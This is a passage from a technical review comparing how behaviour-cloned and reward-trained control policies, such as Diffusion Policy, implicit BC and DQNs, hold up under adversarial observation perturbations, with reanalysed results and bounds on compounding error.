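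Mohan and colleagues ran the networks on live data from a test car at three crossings and attacked the 97 inputs with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They measured the final displacement error, which is the distance between the last predicted position and the car's true position at that moment. Without an attack, it was below 0.09 m for every network. Ten steps of PGD added the following, in metres:

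| Crossing | Cloned MLP | Cloned Transformer | GAIL-style MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.24 | 6.73 | 5.79 |
| 2 | 7.93 | 5.30 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 5.80 | 6.75 | 5.21 |
| Mean | 6.32 | 6.26 | 6.30 |

The means, calculated here from the three crossings, lie within 6 cm of one another, and each network is the most robust at exactly one crossing. Mohan and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the cloned MLP degrades most under PGD. The MLP degrades least at crossing 1, ranks second at crossing 3, and degrades most at crossing 2, but by less than 3 cm.

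Comparing the policies crossing by crossing gives more support to the idea that form matters. The two networks with the same architecture but different training differ by 0.39 m on average, while the two clones, which have the same training but different architectures, differ by 1.69 m. At crossing 2, both the cloned MLP and the GAIL-style MLP do badly, and the Transformer does much better. Architecture seems to affect which crossings are dangerous, even though it makes no difference to the average.

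However, the training methods in this experiment differ little. The algorithm trains every network on the supervised cloning loss and adds a discriminator term for the GAIL-style policy. Ho and Ermon's GAIL learner has no supervised term and acts in the environment while it learns, whereas this policy saw only recordings. Two policies trained in nearly the same way could be expected to fail in nearly the same way, whatever effect a real change of training signal would have.

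Chance may also account for part of the pattern. Mohan and colleagues report no repeat trainings and no confidence intervals. The clean errors for one network at one crossing vary from row to row (the MLP's at crossing 1 are 0.048, 0.056 and 0.066 m), so each attack seems to have been tested on a separate drive with different traffic. A difference of half a metre between two networks could come from differences in traffic.

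The budget is also hard to interpret, because Mohan and colleagues did not rescale the inputs to a common range. If the units are metres, seconds and radians, a change of 0.05 moves a neighbouring car by 5 cm or alters a speed by 5 cm a second, and neither should affect a sensible prediction. The same change in lane curvature turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. In the mask, it turns a 0 into 0.05, as if the slot held a twentieth of a vehicle, which no working perception system would report. Much of the damage may come from a few such inputs, in which case the comparison between architectures would mainly reflect how each network handles curvature and the mask. Mohan and colleagues leave attacks on separate groups of inputs to future work.

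FGSM did less harm than PGD and hardly distinguished the networks. In eight of the nine cases it added between 1.83 and 1.88 m, and the exception was the GAIL-style policy at crossing 2, with 2.90 m. The loss may explain why a single step did so little. Mohan and colleagues attack the squared error of the predicted positions. If $f(s)$ is the prediction and $\tau$ the recorded trajectory, the gradient is

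$$\nabla_s \|f(s)-\tau\|^2 = 2\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\right)^{\!\top}\big(f(s)-\tau\big).$$

Before the attack, $f(s)-\tau$ is a few centimetres of error in a more or less accidental direction. FGSM uses its whole budget to enlarge that error, even if the network is far more sensitive in another direction. PGD starts from the same place but can change direction after the first step.

Finally, the test was open-loop, so the car did not act on the predictions. A prediction whose endpoint is off by 6 m might cause a crash, or the next prediction might correct it, and an open-loop test cannot distinguish the two cases. It also leaves out the situation in which imitation methods should differ most, where a policy's mistakes change what it sees and it can benefit from having practised recovering from them.

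Mohan and colleagues conclude that architecture and the structure of the state critically influence stability under attack. The differences within each crossing give some support to the claim about architecture. But the study tested no alternative state structure, since all three networks received the same 97 numbers.

### Five ways for a clone to choose an action

Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked five cloning algorithms on simulated robot tasks with camera images. The arm raises a small cube in Lift, moves a drinks can into a bin in Can, fits a square nut over a rod in Square, and pushes a T-shaped block onto a target in Push-T. The policies all use a ResNet-18 image encoder, trained together with the rest of the policy, but differ in what happens after the encoder.

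Vanilla behavior cloning (BC) runs the network once and executes the output. Because it trains on squared error, it tends to average the expert's actions. If the expert sometimes went left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the network may predict a path through the middle. The other four algorithms avoid this in different ways.

LSTM-GMM has a recurrent network, which carries a memory $h$ from step to step, and outputs a mixture of bell curves over actions:

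$$\pi(a|s,h) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu_i,\Sigma_i).$$

One curve can represent going left and another going right. VQ-BeT (vector-quantised behaviour transformer) instead sorts the expert's actions into a codebook of typical movements, at a coarse and a finer level, then uses a Transformer to predict the codes.

Implicit BC learns an energy $E(s,a)$, which should be low for the expert's action and high for others, and acts by looking for $\arg\min_a E(s,a)$. To find this action, it draws 1,024 random candidates, favours those with low energy, adds a little noise to them, and repeats the process with less noise. Training minimises

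$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{e^{-E(s,a)}+\sum_j e^{-E(s,\tilde a_j)}},$$

where $a$ is the expert's action and the $\tilde a_j$ are random alternatives.

Diffusion Policy starts from random noise $a^K$ and turns it into an action in $K = 100$ steps:

$$a^{k-1} = c_k\big(a^k - d_k\, n_\theta(s,a^k,k) + \text{fresh noise}\big).$$

The network $n_\theta$ estimates how much of the current $a^k$ is noise, and $c_k$ and $d_k$ are fixed constants. The result is a plan of 16 actions, and the policy executes eight of them before it takes in another image.

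Patil and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each policy, with $\varepsilon = 0.0625$, or 16 of 256 grey levels. As a baseline they added random noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. The success rates were as follows, with the clean rate first where the paper tabulates it:

| Policy | Lift (clean / noise / attacked) | Can (clean / noise / attacked) | Square (noise / attacked) |
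|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.75 / 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.00 |
| Implicit BC | 0.95 / 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.09 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.00 |

On Can and Square, the attack leaves nearly every policy with a success rate at or near zero. Implicit BC's success rate is that low even without the attack, so its results on those two tasks can't be used to judge its robustness. Any evidence that the form of a cloned policy matters under this attack has to come from Lift, the easiest task, where a robot can make sizeable errors and still succeed.

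On Lift, implicit BC was the only one of the five policies whose success rate did not fall to zero under its own perturbation. Even Diffusion Policy, which Patil and colleagues rank as the most robust, fell to zero. Implicit BC's success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.64, but random noise also lowered it to 0.80, so the deliberate pattern accounts for only about half of the loss. The protocol of 50 starting positions and three seeds implies 150 trials per figure, which would give the remaining difference of 0.16 a standard error of about 0.05.

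The figures for implicit BC are also inconsistent. On Push-T, Patil and colleagues report a score of 0.14 in one table, under the perturbation computed for that policy, and 0.63 in another, under what appears to be the same kind of attack. This gap is larger than most of the differences between algorithms that they are trying to explain.

Patil and colleagues trained vanilla BC and VQ-BeT themselves but took LSTM-GMM, implicit BC and Diffusion Policy from published checkpoints. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how carefully each policy was tuned.

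### Whether randomness protects a policy

Patil and colleagues attribute the relative robustness of implicit BC and Diffusion Policy to randomness in how these policies select actions. An attacker cannot know in advance which candidates implicit BC will draw or which noise Diffusion Policy will start from. If this explanation is right, the form of the policy matters a great deal, and a reward-trained policy that selected its actions the same way should also benefit.

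Some of their own results count against this explanation. Under PGD, which computes a new perturbation for each observation, vanilla BC, the policy with no randomness, did best of the five on Lift. It succeeded in 48 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for Diffusion Policy and 21 per cent for implicit BC. The order of these three was reversed on Push-T, where vanilla BC scored 0.08, Diffusion Policy 0.23 and implicit BC 0.38, so the explanation can hold on only one of the two tasks.

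The Lift results also suggest that the PGD attack fell well short of the worst case. Vanilla BC kept 0.48 under PGD and Diffusion Policy kept 0.25, but both dropped to zero under the fixed pattern. The best attack that adapts to each frame would have done at least as much harm as the fixed one. One possible reason for the shortfall is that PGD maximises the error of each action separately. It may push the arm left at one moment and right at the next, whereas a fixed pattern can push it the same way throughout.

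There is a more general reason to distrust robustness that seems to come from randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for image classifiers. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients, and better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Randomness is one way to spoil a gradient. If the output depends on a random draw $z$ as well as on the input, the gradient for a single draw may be mostly noise. The remedy is to attack the average:

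$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[J(f(x+\delta,z))\big], \qquad \nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_z[J]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta J(f(x+\delta,z_i)).$$

To see how much averaging can help, suppose that the gradient at each pixel is normally distributed over the random draws, with a mean one tenth as large as its standard deviation. A single draw gives the correct sign 54 per cent of the time, and the average of 100 draws gives it 84 per cent of the time. In a roughly linear network, the strength of the attack is proportional to the share of correct signs minus the share of wrong ones, so averaging raises it from 8 to 68 per cent of its maximum with no change in the policy or the budget.

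Averaging can also show that the protection is real. If an attack needs to brighten a pixel for half of the draws and darken it for the other half, the averaged gradient is zero, and no single perturbation works against both halves. Surviving a well-averaged attack is stronger evidence of a policy's robustness than surviving an attack based on single draws. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a random defence for classifiers now have to include checks for spoiled gradients. Those checks are not conclusive, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

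For Diffusion Policy, an earlier experiment comes close to the test that is needed. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, were the first, to their knowledge, to attack policies of this kind. The obvious method is to run all the denoising steps and follow the gradient of the final action back to the image. They proposed instead to take a good plan $\tau^*$, add a known amount of noise to it, and perturb the image $I$ so that the network misjudges that noise:

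$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{k,\,n_k}\big\|\,n_\theta(I+\delta,\;\tau^*+n_k,\;k)-n_k\big\|^2.$$

Each PGD step draws a new denoising step $k$ and new noise $n_k$, so the attack averages over the policy's randomness as it proceeds. In the targeted version, the attacker replaces $\tau^*$ with a bad plan and minimises the same quantity, which makes the bad plan look right to the network. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on one Diffusion Policy for Lift, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 50 steps. The policy's success rates were:

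| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Through the full denoising chain | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Through a chain shortened to eight steps | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| On the noise estimate | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The policy and the budget are the same in every cell, yet the success rate ranges from 100 per cent to almost zero. An experimenter who tried only the untargeted attack through the full chain would have concluded that the policy was completely robust. For the untargeted attack on the noise estimate, the number of steps also matters. In a separate test with a slightly different step size, the policy succeeded in 94 per cent of trials after ten steps and 66 per cent after 50.

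Chen and colleagues also tried fixed perturbations on Lift. The policy's success rate was 0.80 under untargeted perturbations and 0.94 under targeted ones, compared with 0.02 under the targeted attack that adapted to each frame. Patil and colleagues' PGD attack had about twice the budget but still left Diffusion Policy with a success rate of 0.25 on the same task, which is further evidence that this attack was far from the worst case. The policies differed, though, since Patil and colleagues tested one with a convolutional denoising network and these figures from Chen and colleagues are for a Transformer.

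Averaging may not fully explain why the attack is stronger. The noise estimate requires only one pass through the network, while the gradient of the final action must be propagated back through the whole chain. Athalye and colleagues list repeated evaluation of a network as a separate cause of useless gradients. Either way, the apparent protection came largely from the difficulty of computing a good attack.

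Implicit BC is a different case, because its energy function contains no randomness. An attacker with the weights can compute the exact gradient of $E(s,a)$ for any action. Patil and colleagues' untargeted attack raises the energy of the action that the policy would have chosen on the clean image. This can fail for a reason unrelated to chance. The policy picks the action with the lowest energy, so raising the energy of every action by the same amount changes nothing. The training loss above doesn't change either if one adds a term $c(s)$ to all the energies, so the overall level is arbitrary. An attack can therefore spend much of its budget on raising the level while the best action remains the best. A better loss would be

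$$E(s+\delta,a_{\text{clean}})-\min_{a\neq a_{\text{clean}}}E(s+\delta,a),$$

with the minimum over actions that differ noticeably from the clean one. This is the counterpart of attacking the action margin of a DQN. Patil and colleagues' targeted attack does compare energies, over several sets of random candidates, and is sounder in this respect. Until somebody tries an untargeted attack of the same kind, implicit BC's good result on Lift may be due to the attacker's choice of loss.

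Patil and colleagues' second explanation for Diffusion Policy's robustness is that it commits to several actions at a time. When they had it execute more actions from each plan, it became more robust to the universal perturbation. They suggest that a policy that takes in new observations less often has fewer chances to compound its errors. Every action still depends on a perturbed image, so the benefit would have to come from responding to perturbed images less often. This explanation is easier to test across training methods than the one about randomness, because a policy trained on reward can also output eight actions at once. If committing to several actions is what helps, that policy should gain about as much robustness as one cloned from demonstrations.

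### Perturbations that carry over from one clone to another

If the form of the policy determined its weak points, a perturbation computed on one algorithm would do little to another. Patil and colleagues tested this by applying each universal perturbation to all five policies. On Push-T, where the score is the share of the target that the block covers, Patil and colleagues obtained these results, with one column for each perturbation:

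| Policy attacked | Random noise | From vanilla BC | From LSTM-GMM | From implicit BC | From Diffusion Policy | From VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Implicit BC | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

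Most of these perturbations did far more harm than noise of similar size. LSTM-GMM scored at most 0.14 under any of them. Although their loss functions and action procedures differ, four of the five policies appear to rely on some of the same fragile image features. This is evidence against the strong view that robustness depends only on the policy's form.

Diffusion Policy is the exception. Vanilla BC's perturbation reduced its success rate to 0.80, barely below the 0.82 under random noise, while the perturbation computed on Diffusion Policy reduced vanilla BC to 0.27. On Square, Diffusion Policy's perturbation reduced both vanilla BC and LSTM-GMM to zero, while the other policies' perturbations left Diffusion Policy at 0.94 or higher. It was less robust on Can, where the perturbations from vanilla BC and VQ-BeT each cut its success rate to 0.42. Diffusion Policy would be the hardest of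 the five to harm without access to the weights, although the perturbation computed on it defeats it.

On Lift, perturbations transferred much less. The one from vanilla BC reduced LSTM-GMM's score to zero but left VQ-BeT at 0.94 and Diffusion Policy at 1.00. Implicit BC fell from 0.95 without perturbation to 0.80, but random noise alone also lowered it to 0.80, so the drop is not evidence of transfer.

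The image encoder also seems to matter. Patil and colleagues applied perturbations computed on their ResNet-18 policies to policies that used the same algorithm with a larger encoder, ResNet-50. On Lift, Diffusion Policy with the larger encoder still succeeded in every trial, VQ-BeT in 98 per cent and vanilla BC in 75 per cent. On Can, the transferred perturbation cut Diffusion Policy's success rate from 87.5 to 30 per cent. A new encoder sometimes blocks an attack, but this shows only that its weak points are different. The larger policies may be just as vulnerable to perturbations computed on them.

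Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that their attack on Diffusion Policy works through the encoder. They compared the encoder's output for 1,000 images with and without a perturbation, and found that successful perturbations shifted it much further than random noise did. This makes the procedure for choosing actions look less important, since every policy that works from images, including a reward-trained one, needs some kind of encoder. The training signal could still matter, because in these policies the loss also shapes the encoder's weights. Two encoders with identical architectures can respond to different features if one learned from reward and the other from demonstrations. Patil and colleagues did not apply their perturbations to a reward-trained policy.

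### Smooth and jagged value functions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper, varied the form of reward-trained policies by comparing a double DQN with a much simpler Q-learner on two classic control problems. In cart-pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in mountain car it rocks an underpowered car out of a valley. In both, the policy observes a few physical quantities, such as positions and speeds, rather than images.

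The simpler learner represents the value of an action as a weighted sum of fixed bumps, called radial basis functions:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_{a,i}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|s-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Only the weights $w_{a,i}$ change during training. Pattanaik and colleagues call the method linearly parameterised because the function is linear in those weights, though it is nonlinear in the state. For each state, their attack searched for a nearby observation that would lead the policy to a worse action, as measured by the policy's own Q-values. They bounded the perturbation by its Euclidean length rather than by the largest change to any one input.

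In the curves that Pattanaik and colleagues plot, the simpler policies held up better than the double DQNs on both problems. Their explanation is that the bumps give a smooth function, while a network with the common ReLU activation is made of many flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so its preferred action can change abruptly. The settings they report are consistent with this. On cart-pole they scaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and gave each bump a variance of $2/9$, or a standard deviation of 0.47, which is nearly half the range. A shift of 0.05 in the observation then changes a bump's height by at most about 6 per cent of its peak, so the Q-values cannot move far unless the weights are very large.

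This result strengthens the case that form matters, since both policies learned from the same reward. A smooth function might protect a cloned policy too, though Pattanaik and colleagues did not test this. However, the training procedures differed along with the functions, because the simpler learner typically trains without the replay memory and separate target network of a double DQN. The attack also depends on the victim's estimate of which action is worst. If the simpler policy's estimates were worse, they would have misled the attacker, and some of the policy's apparent robustness would come from those errors.

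## Why the training signal could change sensitivity to attack

An attack on the observation lowers a policy's return only if the perturbation changes the action and the changed action does harm. The training signal could affect either step. Researchers have proposed some mechanisms that would make cloned policies more vulnerable and others that would make reward-trained policies more vulnerable. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from policies that were not under attack.

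### What a wrong action costs

The best-known argument against cloning is about the states a policy trains on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's errors compound, so its loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared that result with a linear bound for learners that train on states they reach themselves.

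Take a task of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that at step $t$ of the expert's trajectories the clone would choose a wrong action with probability $\eta_t$, and let $\eta$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake the clone visits the same states as the expert, so the first mistake falls at step $t$ with probability at most $\eta_t$. After it, the clone may be somewhere it has never trained, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. The extra cost is therefore at most

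$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\;=\;T^2\eta.$$

With $T = 50$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound is 25, half the largest possible cost for the task. If the clone is equally likely to err at every step, the sum on the left is 12.75, and it still grows with $T^2$.

Now suppose that a learner errs with average probability $\eta$ on the states it visits itself, and that one wrong action followed by expert play adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the outcome only if it errs there, and then by at most $u$. Full control by the learner is $T$ such changes away from full control by the expert, so

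$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi_E)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}u\,\eta_t\;=\;J(\pi_E)+uT\eta,$$

where $J$ is the total expected cost. With $u = 3$, the extra cost is at most 1.5.

The difference between 25 and 1.5 assumes that errors stay rare on the learner's own states and that the expert could recover from them. If a single mistake is fatal, $u$ is close to $T$ and the second bound is also 25. Demonstrations alone do not guarantee a low error rate on the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues obtain one with DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the learner, asks the expert to label the states it reached, adds them to the data and trains again. DAgger uses no reward, so the benefit comes from acting in the environment. Policies trained by DQN, PPO, GAIL and online IQ-Learn should all benefit to some degree, although the theorem does not cover them directly.

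Even for clones, quadratic growth is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning with the usual log-probability loss can keep the clone's lost reward linear in the length of the task. They assume a deterministic expert, one network for all time steps, and a class of policies that includes the expert's own. The rough argument is that a candidate policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of games fits $n$ recorded games perfectly with probability $(1-p)^n$. With enough recordings, any candidate that still fits must have a small $p$, and it loses at most $T$ in each game where it departs, or $pT$ on average. In tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the share of available reward that the clone lost did not grow with the length of the task. For experts that choose at random, as human demonstrators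 in effect often do, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

The argument so far covers the damage a wrong action does, but not how easily an attacker can cause one. The error rate under attack, $\eta$, depends on the network and the attacker's budget, and neither theorem limits it. Both theorems still apply to an attacked policy, because a fixed policy combined with a fixed attacker is itself a policy, with a higher error rate. In the example, the total cost cannot exceed 50. The quadratic bound reaches 50 when the attacker causes errors in 2 per cent of states, and the linear bound reaches it at 33 per cent. Between those rates, the ability to recover could protect a policy substantially. If the attacker changes the action in most frames, both bounds exceed 50 and guarantee nothing. Compounding error should therefore matter most for weak or occasional attacks,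 and least for attacks that perturb every frame and nearly always succeed.

The case against cloning is stronger where actions are continuous, as in robotics. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks in which a clone's error grows exponentially with the horizon, even though disturbances die away quickly both without control and under the expert's control. The learner could be in either of two systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations do not reveal which. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other, so a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations well must destabilise one of the two.

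A simple case shows what instability would do under attack. Suppose that a false observation pushes the robot off course by $\delta$ at every step, and that the policy's corrections multiply the existing deviation by $c$. After 50 steps the total deviation is

$$\delta\,(1+c+c^2+\dots+c^{49}),$$

which is about $10\delta$ if $c = 0.9$ and about $1{,}164\delta$ if $c = 1.1$. The attacker has changed each action by the same amount in both cases. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats compounding error in these terms, as a question of how sensitive the dynamics are to disturbances of the state or the control input.

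The result of Simchowitz and colleagues covers any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including IRL without further interaction and offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded rewards. It therefore also doesn't divide policies by training signal. Plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the states. In their simulation of a hard case, a clone that minimised squared error drifted badly, Diffusion Policy did better, and executing several actions from each prediction helped further. Sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable without control.

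Similarly, Patil and colleagues found that Diffusion Policy resisted a universal perturbation better when it executed more actions from each plan. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a possible reason. For deterministic, smooth dynamics, the error of a clone that responds to each new state can compound as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while committing to $k$ actions at a time reduces the growth to the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H = 48$ and $k = 8$, these are about $3\times10^{14}$ and $5\times10^{5}$. A policy that acts on old observations achieves the same reduction, so the gain seems to come from reacting late. Reacting late to a false image might likewise amplify the resulting error less.

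The theorems and simulations in this literature assume accurate observations. Compounding errors could plausibly make clones lose more under attack than reward-trained policies do, but this remains a conjecture.

### How large a perturbation it takes to change an action

Whether an attack changes the action depends on the action margin and on how fast the margin shrinks as the input changes. Let the scores be linear, $z_a(x) = w_a^\top x + b_a$, and let action 1 lead action 2 by a margin $m(x) = z_1(x) - z_2(x)$. By the same arithmetic that explains FGSM's effect on a linear function, an attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower this margin by at most $\varepsilon\,\|w_1-w_2\|_1$, where $\|w_1-w_2\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weight differences. Unless some pixels are already at the end of their range, an attack can therefore overturn the choice, or at least produce a tie, exactly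 when

$$m(x)\le\varepsilon\,\|w_1-w_2\|_1.$$

A stack of Atari frames has 28,224 values. If the weight differences have a mean absolute size of 0.001, their absolute values sum to 28.2, and with $\varepsilon = 1/255$, or one grey level, the threshold is about 0.11. A budget of less than half a grey level is enough to flip a margin of 0.05.

Now multiply all the scores by 40. The margin becomes 2, which looks much safer, but the threshold rises to 4.4 and the same perturbation flips the same choice. A comparison between policies should use the ratio

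$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\|w_1-w_2\|_1},$$

the smallest budget that can produce a tie. For a neural network, the gradient of the margin takes the place of $w_1-w_2$, and the ratio is accurate only as far as the network is roughly linear.

The scale matters because DQNs and clones express their scores in different units. Suppose moving the Pong paddle up at once wins a point 60 steps later, and waiting one step delays the point by one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the DQN's margin is the difference in value between the two actions, $0.99^{60} - 0.99^{61}$, or about 0.005. A clone of a player who nearly always moves at once might give that move a probability of 99 per cent and waiting 1 per cent, a log-probability margin of $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. The clone's margin is more than 800 times the DQN's, but this ratio does not show which policy is easier to attack.

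IQ-Learn helps with part of this problem. Garg and colleagues define its policy as a softmax of the Q-values, so the difference between two actions' Q-values equals the difference between their log-probabilities. IQ-Learn's margins are therefore in the same units as a clone's, but not a DQN's.

The training signal could still affect the ratio $\varepsilon^*$, and there are arguments in both directions. The cloning loss trains the network to separate the expert's action from the others in every recorded state, including states where the choice hardly matters. A DQN's squared loss has no term that directly encourages this separation. If the true difference between two actions is 0.005, ignoring it adds only about $0.005^2 = 0.000025$ to the squared error, so small approximation errors can exceed the difference. By this argument, a DQN's actions should be easier to flip than a clone's in most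 frames.

Those flips would also lose little reward if the two actions differ in value by only 0.005 and the policy plays well afterwards. The number $u$ in the linear bound is the largest such difference, so in a forgiving task, where $u$ is small, every true Q-margin is small and any isolated mistake loses little. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the difference in value is large, and the DQN's loss strongly pushes the network to represent it, but the cloning loss gives that frame no more weight than any other. A clone might therefore change its action less often than a DQN and still lose more points.

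The inequality is simple algebra, but the claim that one training signal produces larger values of $\varepsilon^*$, or produces them where the stakes are higher, is conjecture. Huang and colleagues found that DQNs were more susceptible to attack than TRPO and A3C policies. This is consistent with small Q-margins, since the other two methods output action probabilities, but any other difference between the algorithms could also explain it.

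### A limit on lost return that ignores the training method

Zhang and colleagues connect the change in action to the loss of return in a single bound. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the policy's value without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the strongest permitted attacker. Then

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

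$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max_{s,a,s'}|R(s,a,s')|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no action has a positive probability in both. The constant $\alpha$ depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward. The bound does not depend on how the policy was trained, so a clone and a DQN whose action probabilities change by the same amount have the same guarantee. The training signal can affect the guarantee only by changing how much those probabilities change.

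In practice the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, as in Pong, $\alpha$ is 19,802. Values then lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce a value by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if the total variation distance stays below about 1 per cent in every state. For a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1. The bound is therefore uninformative if an attacker can change the policy's action in even one state, whether the policy learned from reward or from demonstrations.

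For policies that act at random to some extent, the bound does point to a way in which training might matter. Zhang and colleagues use the inequality $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. For a single continuous action with a normal distribution of fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives

$$D_{TV}\le\frac{|\mu_s-\mu_{\hat s}|}{2\sigma},$$

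where $\mu_s$ is the mean action in state $s$. A shift of 0.02 in the mean gives at most 0.01 if $\sigma = 1$, but up to 0.1 if $\sigma = 0.1$. PPO needs randomness in order to explore, and maximum-entropy IRL rewards it explicitly. A clone of a deterministic expert can improve its likelihood by shrinking $\sigma$ towards zero. Policies from PPO or IRL might therefore change their action distributions less under the same perturbation. The advantage disappears if the experimenter switches off the randomness at test time, and the randomness may reduce clean performance. Nobody appears to have compared clones and reward-trained policies on this point.

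Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, derive a bound that replaces the worst state with an average. It covers an attacker who wants to steer the policy towards any goal, with its own reward $R_{\text{tgt}}$ of at most $\bar R$. If $\Delta$ is the attacker's gain in expected return and $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy under attack, then

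$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\bar R}\right)^2\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

Setting $R_{\text{tgt}} = -R$ gives the ordinary attack on return. Early steps count more than late ones. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a change at step 100 has 37 per cent of the weight of a change at the start.

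The states in this average come from $d_\pi^t$, the distribution of states that the policy reaches at step $t$ without an attack. For a good clone, these are close to the expert's states, on which it trained. If an attack hardly changes the clone's action probabilities in these states, the attacker cannot drive it far into unfamiliar ones, however badly it would act there. This weakens the argument from compounding error, since a lack of practice in recovering matters only after the attacker has changed some actions in familiar states.

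A policy is harder to attack if small changes in its input change its actions only slightly, and this smoothness may also limit compounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the performance loss of a clone trained by regression grows at most linearly with the horizon if the dynamics are suitably stable and small changes in state change the clone's action distribution only slightly in total variation. That result concerns changes in the true state, so a clone could meet these conditions and still respond sharply to pixel patterns that no real state produces.

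The link between stable action probabilities and robustness has the most direct support of those discussed so far. Yamabe and colleagues, for instance, found that PPO policies trained for smoother outputs resisted their attacks better than undefended ones. However, they compared only reward-trained policies, so their experiment does not show whether training on demonstrations or on reward produces more stable probabilities.

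### Robust rewards and robust policies

Fu and colleagues introduced AIRL to recover robust rewards from demonstrations. Their robustness claim is about the reward function, so it does not establish an advantage for policies learned from demonstrations. To test the claim, they learn a reward in one environment and train a new policy on it in another with different dynamics. The new policy should do well if the reward captures what the expert wanted and not how the original environment worked.

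The first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy optimised on it under new dynamics was optimal. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage function of the original environment, which already includes the effects of that environment's dynamics. A policy optimised on that reward under the new dynamics was only slightly better than random.

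An observation attack does not change the environment's dynamics, and the policy cannot retrain in response. Zhang and colleagues therefore list Fu and colleagues' work among approaches to a different setting from theirs.

Even a perfectly recovered reward cannot make the resulting policy more robust than one trained on the true reward. The true reward transfers to any dynamics by definition, yet the policies that Huang and colleagues trained on it failed under tiny perturbations. If AIRL recovered the same reward and optimised a policy on it with the same algorithm and network, that policy should have the same weaknesses.

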